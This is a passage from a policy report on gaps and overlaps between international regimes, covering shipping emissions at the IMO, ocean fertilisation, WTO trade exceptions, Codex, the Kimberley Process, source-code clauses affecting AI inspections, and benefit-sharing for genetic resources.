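Adopting such an amendment takes a two-thirds majority of the states that vote. In October 2025, after the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, which required only a simple majority. Unlike the CCW, the IMO can decide by majority vote, but this case suggests that voting does not protect a proposal when a large and determined group wants delay.

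In September 2026, 29 years after Kyoto sent shipping emissions to the IMO, the framework seemed to have come through a week of negotiations largely intact, despite American and oil producers' efforts to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). A later working group ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued there that any mandatory contribution fell outside MARPOL Annex VI, the treaty annex on air pollution from ships (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*). If they were right, the framework would face a mandate gap as well as a rule gap.

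The IMO's environment committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not hold the postponed vote. Members instead approved an outline for a new package of measures. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a single line of targets would replace the two, then split in two at an unspecified date. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects that pay them a return, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how the investment option would work.

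Negotiations on the new text resume in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that, under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that a forced result could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. He has a point, since flag states would have to apply the rules. But most countries had backed the framework's core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and the compromise moves towards the minority's position. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister spoke of turning to other forums, such as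 the International Court of Justice, which would be forum shopping by supporters of a rule.

### Ocean fertilisation

Plankton absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, but in parts of the ocean a lack of iron limits their growth. Adding iron makes them bloom, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. In 2007 a US company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. Nobody knew how much carbon would stay down or what the blooms would do to marine life.

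The nearest forum was the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty that bans most dumping of waste at sea and updates the London Convention of 1972. Its definition of dumping excludes material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, as long as the placement does not conflict with the treaty's aims. Iron fertiliser has such a purpose, so a company could argue that the treaty did not apply.

In 2008 the parties closed this loophole by interpreting the two treaties to cover ocean fertilisation, and decided that nobody should carry it out except for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing such research, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. Both decisions were non-binding resolutions. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village in Canada spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material in the Pacific anyway.

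In October 2013 the parties adopted a binding amendment that prohibits any form of marine geoengineering listed in an annex, unless the annex provides for permits. The only technique listed is ocean fertilisation, which can be permitted only for research. Governments can add new techniques to the annex without writing another treaty, which is sensible for a field that changes quickly.

The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and the United Kingdom became the first to accept it only in June 2016 (Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016)). Nine of the 55 parties had accepted it by late 2025, and 37 are needed (IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025)). The 2026 report *Marine geoengineering*, by OSPAR, the commission for a treaty on the North-East Atlantic, still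 puts the number at nine. In 2013, the Protocol had 43 parties (PortNews, 2013), so 29 acceptances would have been enough. Each new party that does not also accept the amendment makes it harder to bring into force.

Companies now propose adding alkaline minerals to seawater or sinking plant matter. Parties want to list these techniques as well, but disagree about whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force. IEAGHG, a research programme on carbon capture, noted concern that some projects linked to carbon credits lack permits or do not share their science. The parties repeated in 2023 that everyone should defer such activities except for research, and in 2025 they drew up a work plan to increase ratifications, according to an IMO statement. Even if it enters into force, the amendment would not bind the United States, which belongs to the older Convention but not the Protocol.

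### Does a loose complex adapt better?

Keohane and Victor gave two reasons to prefer a regime complex: different groups of states can accept different rules on different issues, and rules can change at different speeds. They argued that a comprehensive regime, by contrast, is a monopoly that is hard to repair or replace. Oil exporters, they noted, had for years kept the UNFCCC from adopting voting rules, and Kazakhstan had tried for over a decade to take on a more demanding status under Kyoto but could not get permission. The UNFCCC has not obviously become quicker to adapt. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *A tale of two COPs* (2026) reports that the UNFCCC's November 2026 conference in Antalya closed without the usual "cover decisions", which express the parties' shared priorities.

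HFCs are their best example. In 2010 they noted that governments frustrated with the UNFCCC were exploring the ozone treaty as an alternative, and in 2016 that treaty adopted the HFC rule that the climate treaties had not produced. Cihon and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history, citing it as an example of the contradictory policies that arise when no central authority manages a set of treaties. The two readings are compatible, because dividing the work between treaties helped to create the problem and the second treaty then offered a way to address it.

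It is less clear that the loose arrangement of forums explains the success. The production limits, the fund, the trade ban and nearly universal membership all belonged to one tightly organised treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Even the four schedules, a good example of the flexibility that Keohane and Victor wanted, came from bargaining within it. The HFC case may show that a gap is easier to fill when a strong forum already covers a neighbouring issue.

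Shipping counts against Keohane and Victor's argument, or at least limits it, because sending the subject to a specialised body did not get it away from the oil exporters, who are also members of the IMO. Keohane and Victor could reply that they claimed advantages only for a regime complex that meets six criteria: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability and epistemic quality, meaning rules that fit the science and can change with it. The IMO's shifting text fails on determinacy, since a shipowner ordering a vessel today cannot tell what fuel the rules will favour in 2035. But effectiveness is one of the criteria, so a complex that fails to work can never count against the theory, which makes the theory less useful for predicting whether a given gap will close.

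### Which gaps closed, and why

| Case | Did a forum accept jurisdiction? | Did it adopt a rule? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs | Yes, the ozone treaty in 2016 | Yes, binding and in force since 2019 | Probably; production fell in 2024, but HFC-23 reports do not match measurements |
| Aviation | Yes, ICAO | Yes, CORSIA in 2016, limited to growth above a baseline | Too early to tell; the first credits are due by January 2028 |
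| Shipping | Yes, the IMO, though some states now dispute its power to require payments | In part; efficiency rules, but no fuel standard or price | Not enough; ships became more efficient while total emissions rose |
| Ocean fertilisation | Yes, by interpretation in 2008 | Only non-binding resolutions; the 2013 amendment is not in force | Unclear; commercial attempts have been rare, perhaps for other reasons |

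The gap is closest to closed for HFCs. Aviation has a rule, but its effect is not yet known. The ozone treaty had practical advantages that the IMO lacked. Fairly few companies make HFCs, substitutes were already on sale for many uses, and some large American producers backed the amendment because they also sold the replacements. By contrast, clean fuels for shipping are still scarce and expensive.

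The terms on offer also differed. India and the Gulf states, which had the most to lose from an early limit on refrigerants, got later dates and possible exemptions for hot climates, and India could draw on the fund. A state that stayed out of the refrigerant agreement would eventually lose its suppliers. The shipping framework also had a fund, but it offered little to countries that sell oil, and they could block the framework without losing anything. The United States went further and threatened to punish states that voted for it. Few governments seem to oppose the ocean fertilisation amendment, but hardly any have a pressing reason to spend parliamentary time on it while the activity remains rare.

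In all three cases, a forum's lack of a clear mandate was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. The London parties dealt with it in a single resolution. The objection that HFCs lay outside the ozone treaty faded once the objectors had terms they could accept. At the IMO, the argument that Annex VI does not allow mandatory payments gained support only when a charge on emissions was close to adoption.

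## What happened where trade rules met food safety, the environment and human rights?

On its face, the Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it breaks WTO rules. WTO members promise to treat all trading partners alike, to treat imports no worse than local goods, and not to ban imports. The same promises restrict a government that wants to keep out beef it thinks unsafe, shrimp from boats that drown turtles, or diamonds that fund a war. The WTO has no authority to decide how safe beef should be, but it can authorise one member to raise tariffs against another that breaks trade rules, a penalty few other international bodies have. Its rules can therefore strengthen another forum's work or obstruct it.

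### How WTO law makes room for other aims

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, lists purposes for which members may depart from their trade commitments. They include protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. Since a 1996 ruling on American petrol standards, judges have asked first whether a measure is closely enough connected to a listed purpose, and then whether the government applies it without "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries. Several well-known measures have passed the first test and failed the second. The list does not include human rights, though public morals may cover some of them. The WTO's services agreement has a similar list that adds privacy and leaves out conservation.

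The security exception differs because it lets a member do what "it considers necessary". Members argued for decades over whether such claims could be reviewed. In 2019 a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on transit held that judges may check whether a war or similar emergency exists, but should then give the government wide latitude. The United States rejects even that much review. Its refusal to approve new judges has also left the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it.

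Exceptions to trade rules only excuse a government that has already made its own rule. The WTO agreements on food safety and on technical regulations go further by referring governments to standards that other organisations write.

### Codex and the WTO's food safety agreement

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies founded in the early 1960s, writes standards on matters such as pesticide residues, additives and labelling. For three decades, a Codex standard had no force in a country until the government accepted it, and governments could accept it with deviations or ignore it.

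The WTO's food safety agreement changed this in 1995 without altering a word of Codex's founding texts:

1. The agreement named Codex as the source of international standards on food safety.
2. It required WTO members to base their food safety measures on those standards where they exist.
3. It presumed that a measure conforming to a Codex standard was lawful.
4. It let a government choose stricter protection, but only with a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment.
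5. It opened breaches to the WTO's dispute system, and so to retaliation.

Codex standards are still voluntary, but a government that departs from one may have to defend its science before a trade panel. Following the standard largely avoids this. In 2005 Codex dropped its old acceptance procedure, which by then served little purpose.

The WTO's use of Codex standards can change what governments do, as a dispute over sardines shows. The EU allowed only one species, from European waters, to be called "sardines", while a 1978 Codex standard allowed Peru's species to use the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the Appellate Body held, under the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its law. The EU changed the law the next year.

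In 1991 Codex members refused to adopt residue limits for growth hormones in cattle. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, they adopted limits in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada then relied on those limits to challenge the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The WTO Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the EU could aim for a higher level of protection than Codex, but that no adequate risk assessment supported the ban. The EU kept the ban anyway. It accepted US retaliation worth up to US$116.8 million a year until 2009, when the two sides settled on a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle.

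Such votes are a drawback of Codex's new importance. In 2012 its members adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The EU, China and Russia opposed them. Taiwan, which is a WTO member but has no seat in Codex, legalised beef with ractopamine residues within weeks. Members voted again in 2023 on a similar drug, zilpaterol. Most Codex standards still pass by consensus, and a contested vote is not necessarily a bad one. But in the sardines case the Appellate Body held that a standard need not be adopted by consensus to count under WTO rules, so one that passes by a two-vote margin can carry the same legal weight as one that passes unanimously. This gives delegates good reason to argue about trade in meetings about residues.

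On the three-step test, the WTO accepted jurisdiction by deferring to Codex, and the rules are binding and detailed. Behaviour changed where that was politically easy. The EU could change its labelling of tinned fish without much public protest, but it accepted years of retaliatory tariffs to keep hormones out of its beef.

### The Kimberley Process and its waiver

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone bought weapons with diamonds. The UN Security Council banned diamonds from Angola's rebels in 1998, but smugglers could carry the stones into a neighbouring country and export them as local ones. Human rights bodies could document what the armies did but had no say over trade. In May 2000, African diamond producers met importing governments, the industry and campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa. That meeting led to a certification scheme called the Kimberley Process, which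 began on 1 January 2003.

Under the Kimberley Process certification scheme, the exporting government seals each parcel of rough diamonds and certifies that it contains no conflict diamonds. The importing government checks the certificate. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the scheme, so a producer that stays out loses almost the whole legal market. That rule is the scheme's main means of enforcement, but it is also the kind of discriminatory import ban that GATT prohibits.

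WTO members dealt with the conflict through a waiver, which suspends named obligations for a set time. In May 2003 the WTO's General Council, in which all members sit, suspended the relevant GATT articles for the scheme with effect from 1 January. The decision left open whether the scheme would otherwise have broken WTO law. Governments could have relied on the public morals or security exceptions if another member sued, but they wanted certainty. They have since renewed the waiver several times.

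Official diamond exports from Sierra Leone rose from about US$10 million in 2000 to more than US$120 million in 2004. Peace probably explains much of the rise, because the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002, before the scheme began. Better evidence of the scheme's effect comes from the Republic of Congo, which it expelled in 2004 for exporting far more diamonds than the country could plausibly mine, and readmitted in 2007 after the country tightened its controls.

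The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds "used by rebel movements or their allies" to finance wars against legitimate governments. This does not cover diamonds from fields that a government seized by killing miners, or from fields where private security companies torture them. In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed more than 200 people while taking control of the Marange fields, according to Human Rights Watch. The scheme halted exports from Marange, then let them resume. Global Witness, whose research had helped start the scheme, left in protest in 2011. The definition also excludes polished stones and Russian diamonds that help pay for the invasion of Ukraine. The G7 countries and the EU have banned Russian diamonds through their own laws since 2024.

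Participants decide by consensus, and a 2025 plenary in Dubai ended without agreement on a wider definition. The scheme has nearly closed the gap it was designed for, but the definition has not been widened, so it still does not cover abuses committed by governments themselves. Most of the AI texts that exclude defence and national security set a similar boundary.

### Shrimp, turtles and the claimed chilling effect

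Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles unless their nets have an escape hatch, called a turtle excluder device. A 1989 US law banned imports of wild shrimp from countries whose turtle protections were not comparable to those of the US. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the law at the WTO. Environmentalists expected the US to lose, because in 1991 a panel had ruled against a US ban on tuna from fleets that killed dolphins. The panel did so partly because it held that a country could not use Article XX to protect animals outside its jurisdiction.

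In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States' ban on shrimp imports because of the way it had been applied. The Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", reading the 1947 phrase in the light of modern environmental treaties, and that the ban related to their conservation. But the United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with Latin American and Caribbean states and given some of them three years to adapt, while Asian exporters got four months and no serious offer of talks. The United States then changed its guidelines to accept other countries' methods if they worked as well, and opened talks around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, ruling that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement first.

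The dispute gave no forum authority over turtle deaths. The WTO judged only the trade measure, and the agreement that Indian Ocean states reached in 2001 is not binding. However, the dispute left in place a US rule that affected foreign fleets. Thailand fitted its trawlers with the devices to keep its access to the US market, which is the kind of change in behaviour sought in the third step.

Critics of the WTO claim more broadly that the threat of a dispute "chills" environmental treaties, because governments that fear losing a case leave trade measures out of new treaties or weaken them. Some evidence supports this. Exporters of genetically modified crops raised WTO law repeatedly during talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in living modified organisms. Its preamble says both that the treaty does not change existing rights and that it is not subordinate to other agreements.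 In 2006 a WTO panel declined to take the Protocol into account in a case against the EU, because the complaining countries had not joined it. Public health provides a clearer example. In 2013 New Zealand's government announced that it would delay plain packaging for cigarettes until the WTO had ruled on Australia's law.

Much of the record suggests otherwise. No WTO panel has condemned a measure that an environmental treaty specifically required. Negotiators put trade restrictions into the Cartagena Protocol despite the objections, and later into the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury and the Kigali Amendment. The WTO secretariat has long counted about 20 trade-related treaties among roughly 250 on the environment. This proves little, because some treaties, such as one on wetlands, have no obvious use for a trade ban, and the count omits any treaty that fear prevented. The New Zealand case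 is persuasive because the government gave its reason in public, which governments seldom do. The evidence supports delay and cautious drafting in particular cases better than it supports a general freeze. WTO members agreed in 2001 to negotiate the relationship between their rules and environmental treaties, but never finished.

### Source code, algorithms and AI inspections

The same difficulty has now reached AI through the digital trade chapters of trade agreements. The best-known clause is Article 19.16 of the agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada). According to the text in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a government may not require a software owner from another member country to reveal its source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling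 or using the software. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from making companies hand over their code to enter a market and then passing it to local rivals.

A regulator may still require a company to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. The chapter also borrows general exceptions from the WTO's services agreement, so a government could defend a health or privacy measure with the two-stage test. The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a police force can insist on seeing the code of software it buys. The clause therefore matters mostly for private employers, banks and landlords, for which the Council of Europe's Framework Convention also has a softer rule.

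Critics think the exception is too narrow. In Policy Options (2026), the legal scholar Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran argued that it works only after harm has occurred and somebody has complained, and that Canadian labour regulators need authority to audit hiring and scheduling systems regularly. The campaign group Public Citizen (2025) said that it may be hard to justify opening an investigation without first seeing the code. The treaty text is broader than these descriptions suggest, since an "inspection" or "examination" does not require a victim. But it must be "specific", so an annual inspection of one named company's hiring software would probably qualify, while a law requiring every developer to file its code before sale probably would not. No panel has settled the point. ICPA, an association for import professionals, had found no completed panel report under the chapter by October, according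 to its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the clause protects a large model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that mainly determine its behaviour. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and ICPA notes that the chapter does not expressly address them. In a July 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky accused technology companies of seeking to extend the protection to weights, and asked the US government to remove source-code secrecy from the agreement. ICPA had found no formal government proposal on weights. The companies have a fair point that weights need protection, since anyone who obtains a copy can run the model. *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the general case for keeping the chapter.

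Inspectors can often assess an AI system without its code or weights, by testing it with sample cases and reading its documentation. The EU AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to judge compliance and those other methods have not been enough. The EU has put source-code clauses into its trade agreements, and evidently considers them compatible with the Act. The exceptions in such clauses vary widely.

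| Agreement | What it protects | When a regulator may still see the code |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA (in force since 2020) | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | No express exception for inspections, but governments may require changes that make software comply with the law |
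| EU–UK trade agreement (2020) | Source code | For courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce (2026, not in force) | Nothing; it has no source-code clause | No limit to make an exception from |

The evidence that these clauses discourage AI regulation has the same weakness as the evidence on environmental treaties. Canada has no AI law, but Rahimian Bajgiran recounts that its bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, not because of a trade complaint. Better evidence comes from the United States, which had promoted such clauses more than anyone.

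On 25 October 2023, at talks on a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, the United States dropped its support for proposals on data flows, data localisation and source code. It had made its own proposals on all three subjects, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said that many countries were re-examining their approaches and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". This suggests that USTR thought the proposals could constrain domestic laws. Industry groups and leaders in Congress immediately protested against the decision.

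The change did not last. Washington released the text of a trade agreement with Indonesia on 20 February 2026, according to Ringel and Crosswy's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* (2026). The agreement again bars forced transfer of source code as a condition of market entry, though Laksonomics' *Indonesia-US ART in Baby Language (Detailed)*, an informal guide, describes an exception for specific regulatory or judicial needs. The USMCA clause also stays as it is for now. The United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, but according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), it remains in force until 2036, with annual reviews. Talks between the United States and Canada have been suspended since August.

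### The WTO's e-commerce agreement in 2026

The WTO talks produced a text, but without a rule on source code. The agreement in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), dated 28 March, covers electronic signatures and invoices, consumer protection, spam and personal data. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. Its preamble welcomes the "safe and responsible" use of digital technologies, but no article deals with AI. It adopts the WTO's general and security exceptions in full and excludes government procurement and most government-held data. The agreement therefore neither stops a government that joins from inspecting an AI system nor requires it to.

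The Agreement on E-Commerce does not even have a secure place within the WTO. An agreement among only some members needs the consent of all WTO members to enter the organization's rules, and its supporters have twice failed to get it. They decided to go ahead on an interim basis instead. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), from Australia's foreign ministry, counted 66 participants with about 70% of world trade. There are now 67, including China and the EU but not the United States.

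India and Pakistan object that participants in the e-commerce deal are using the WTO's institutions without its members' consent. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan does not object to the deal's substance. At the same July meeting, the United States insisted that the text was not a WTO agreement. In October it criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to receive the ratifications, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

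The agreement needs 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 more would be enough, and the participants hope to reach 45 by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026) notes. Meanwhile, the WTO's members as a whole failed in March to renew a 28-year-old ban on e-commerce tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

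AI inspections have not got past the first of the three steps. Trade forums have accepted jurisdiction over what governments may not demand from software companies, but not over what they ought to demand, and the human rights treaty that comes closest to addressing the second question is not in force. The e-commerce agreement lets its parties reopen "outstanding issues" at a review within two years of taking effect, so they could discuss source code again, but any amendment would need consensus among them. Progress in the wider WTO looks further off. On 30 November its director-general told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), and ministers do not meet again until 2028.

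## What happened when intellectual property was split among trade, health and biodiversity bodies?

Most WTO agreements restrict what governments may do to trade. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995, also requires them to grant and enforce patents in almost every field of technology, including medicines. A member that refuses risks the same retaliatory tariffs as one that unlawfully bans imports.

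Other forums already dealt with many of the things companies wanted to patent. Farm and environment ministries had been negotiating over plants for years, and WHO advised governments on essential drugs. Two gaps opened where the forums' work overlapped. No rule settled what a company owed the country whose plant had supplied a valuable gene, and countries without drug factories could not use a right that TRIPS gave them.

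### How five regimes came to claim a seed

For most of history, anyone could carry a seed or a cutting home and plant it. Raustiala and Victor, who coined the term "regime complex" to describe how plant genes are governed, argue that this "common heritage" system broke down because genes became more valuable. A 1961 treaty gave commercial breeders a limited right to stop others from copying their plant varieties. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and American firms then pressed for similar protection abroad. A company could collect a plant in a poor country for free, breed from it, and charge that country's farmers for the result.

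Developing countries took their complaint to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where they held a majority of the votes. In 1983 its members adopted a non-binding undertaking that treated all plant genetic resources as common heritage, including varieties bred by companies. Eight industrialised countries formally recorded reservations.

By 1991 developing countries had changed their minds about treating plant genes as a common heritage open to all. Many hoped drug companies would pay to search tropical forests for useful compounds, as Merck agreed to do in Costa Rica that year, and governments began to see genes as a resource like oil or timber. A 1991 annex to the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources recognised each state's sovereign rights over its plant genes. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity added a duty to share the benefits of using them. Trade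 ministers from nearly all the same states were then finishing TRIPS, which contains no such duty.

The two texts conflict partly because different ministries negotiated them. But Raustiala and Victor think some of the conflict was deliberate, a tactic they call "strategic inconsistency". States that cannot change a rule in its own forum write an incompatible one elsewhere, expecting lawyers to treat the contradiction as a problem to solve. Their examples are the 1983 undertaking and the biodiversity convention's language on patents. They infer the motive largely from one issue's history, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If they are right, this helps explain why overlaps get more attention than gaps, since diplomats can argue over conflicting rules but may not discuss a subject with no rule until somebody raises it.

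### Payment for genes, from samples to data

The contradiction did lead to a solution for crops. Public gene banks had always supplied seeds to anyone. After 1992, they tried to separate samples collected before the convention from later ones. This was expensive and hard to manage because a modern variety can descend from dozens of strains, and nobody could reliably work out how much of its value came from each country.

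In 2001 FAO members agreed on a binding plant treaty, which Raustiala and Victor date to 2002. It pools 35 food crops and 29 feed crops, and anyone may take samples under a standard contract. A company that sells a variety bred from these samples, and stops others from using it for further breeding, owes 0.77% of that variety's sales to a common fund.

The fund received its first payment of this kind only in 2018, about US$119,000 from a vegetable seed company. Breeding a new variety takes years, and a company can avoid the contract by using its own seed collection. The treaty's members spent twelve years and 14 working group meetings on a reform, but talks in Lima in November 2025 ended without consensus, according to IISD's *No Consensus on Measures to Enhance ITPGRFA's Multilateral System*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 28 November 2025* (2025) reported that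 some observers there had thought positions on genetic sequence data impossible to bridge. Many countries that stood to receive money also disliked the terms. According to Bhutan's National Biodiversity Centre, they feared that a revised contract would weaken their sovereign rights over seeds and favour large agribusinesses. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* called the two-year delay a reprieve for countries rich in biodiversity.

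For most other plants, animals and microbes, the biodiversity convention's parties adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010. A researcher who wants a sample must obtain consent from the country that holds it, if that country requires consent, and agree terms for sharing any benefits. The country where the researcher works must take steps to ensure that users there have complied. This duty was the main innovation, because a country of origin could previously do little about a foreign company except sue it abroad. The United States belongs to neither the convention nor the protocol, a large gap in membership.

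While governments were building this system, biologists found ways to work without samples. Laboratories publish gene sequences, which diplomats call digital sequence information, in free databases. A company can download a sequence and have the gene made without handling the organism. Under many countries' reading of Nagoya, a company that takes no sample needs no consent.

In 2024 the convention's parties set up the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that use the data. Payment is voluntary. The suggested rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, so a drug company with revenue of US$10 billion might pay US$10 million. The fund's designers had said it might raise US$1 billion a year. By October 2026, about 20 months after it opened, it had received US$7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

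An analyst at the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Companies also want assurance that a certificate from the fund will protect them from being charged again under national law. The drug industry's international federation has a more fundamental objection: that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use sequence data to discover medicines.

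Basic questions were still open when the parties met in Yerevan in October 2026. In the last days of the talks, the COP17 President asked ministers whether companies should calculate payments on all their revenue or only on revenue from products that use the data (*Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*). The President's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the voluntary rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference in 2028. Under the draft, the fund could start paying out before then only if it reached US$150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected. Governments approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

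WIPO worked on a narrower question, whether patent applicants should reveal where their genetic material came from. Colombia raised it there in 1999, and members adopted a treaty in May 2024. The treaty will require applicants whose inventions are based on genetic resources to disclose the country of origin or the source, and to name any Indigenous people or local community that supplied traditional knowledge. It is not in force because it needs 15 ratifications, as IISD notes, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists four, from Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru.

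A disclosure rule helps a country find out that somebody has used its resources, but it does not oblige anyone to pay. The treaty had 44 signatories in March, according to WIPO (2026), but they did not include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea or any EU member state, all of which can still join. Delegates at WIPO's July assembly hinted at concern about the treaty's future, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). Wendland, in *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, calls for a core group of "friends" to bring the treaty into force and defend it from those who want to undermine it.

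AI may make disclosure harder to apply. At a WHO event in September 2026, the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up drug discovery based on traditional medicine but could also make it harder to trace what the holders of that knowledge had contributed (WHO (2026)).

States narrowed the compensation gap for physical samples, but much of the commercial value then shifted to sequence data, which their rules covered badly. The high seas had no rule on genes when Raustiala and Victor wrote, but now have one that is broader in some respects. The United Nations' *BBNJ Agreement*, the new ocean treaty, covers marine genetic resources and their sequence data, and provides for benefit-sharing. It initially requires developed countries' governments to pay into a fund, so funding does not have to wait for companies to volunteer.

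### Regime shifting and the Doha Declaration

Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* describes how developing countries and their allies moved work on intellectual property into four regimes outside the WTO, those for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. The mandates and officials of those bodies suited them better than the WTO's, and there they questioned existing patent rules and drafted competing ones. Regime shifting is a longer campaign than forum shopping, which can be a single choice of venue, and it often aims to bring the new norms back to the forum with the binding rules. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) links it to "chessboard politics", in which a move in one forum alters what states can do in others.

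The United States had used the same method in the 1980s. It moved patent negotiations into trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return, even though many developing countries insisted that WIPO was the proper forum.

HIV drugs were the most important test. In the late 1990s, a year's combination treatment cost more than US$10,000 a patient in rich countries, far more than most people with the virus could afford. In 1998 a group of drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to bring in cheaper medicines. In 1999 WHO's members passed a resolution calling for public health to come first in drug policy. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights adopted a resolution on access to medicines by 52 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The companies dropped their case the same month.

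Neither body could change a patent rule, but WTO ministers could say how to interpret the existing ones. In Doha in November 2001, they declared that members should interpret TRIPS in a way "supportive of WTO members' right to protect public health". They also confirmed that each government may decide for itself when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent in return for a payment.

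Helfer's account fits this sequence, though the campaign in other forums was not the only influence. A month before Doha, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the US health secretary threatened to buy copies of the antibiotic Cipro unless Bayer cut the price. That made it awkward for Washington to tell poorer countries that they could not do the same with AIDS drugs.

The declaration seems to have affected what governments did. In a 2018 study, Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues found 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used the flexibilities in TRIPS or took steps towards using them. One hundred of these involved compulsory or government-use licences. The study could not show how many cases would have happened without Doha.

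### Article 31(f) and the single shipment system

The ministers at Doha left one problem unsolved. Under Article 31(f) of TRIPS, governments must issue compulsory licences "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". Brazil or India could use such a licence to supply its own people. A country with no drug factory had nobody at home who could make the drug under a licence, and a factory abroad working under a compulsory licence had to sell most of its output in its own country.

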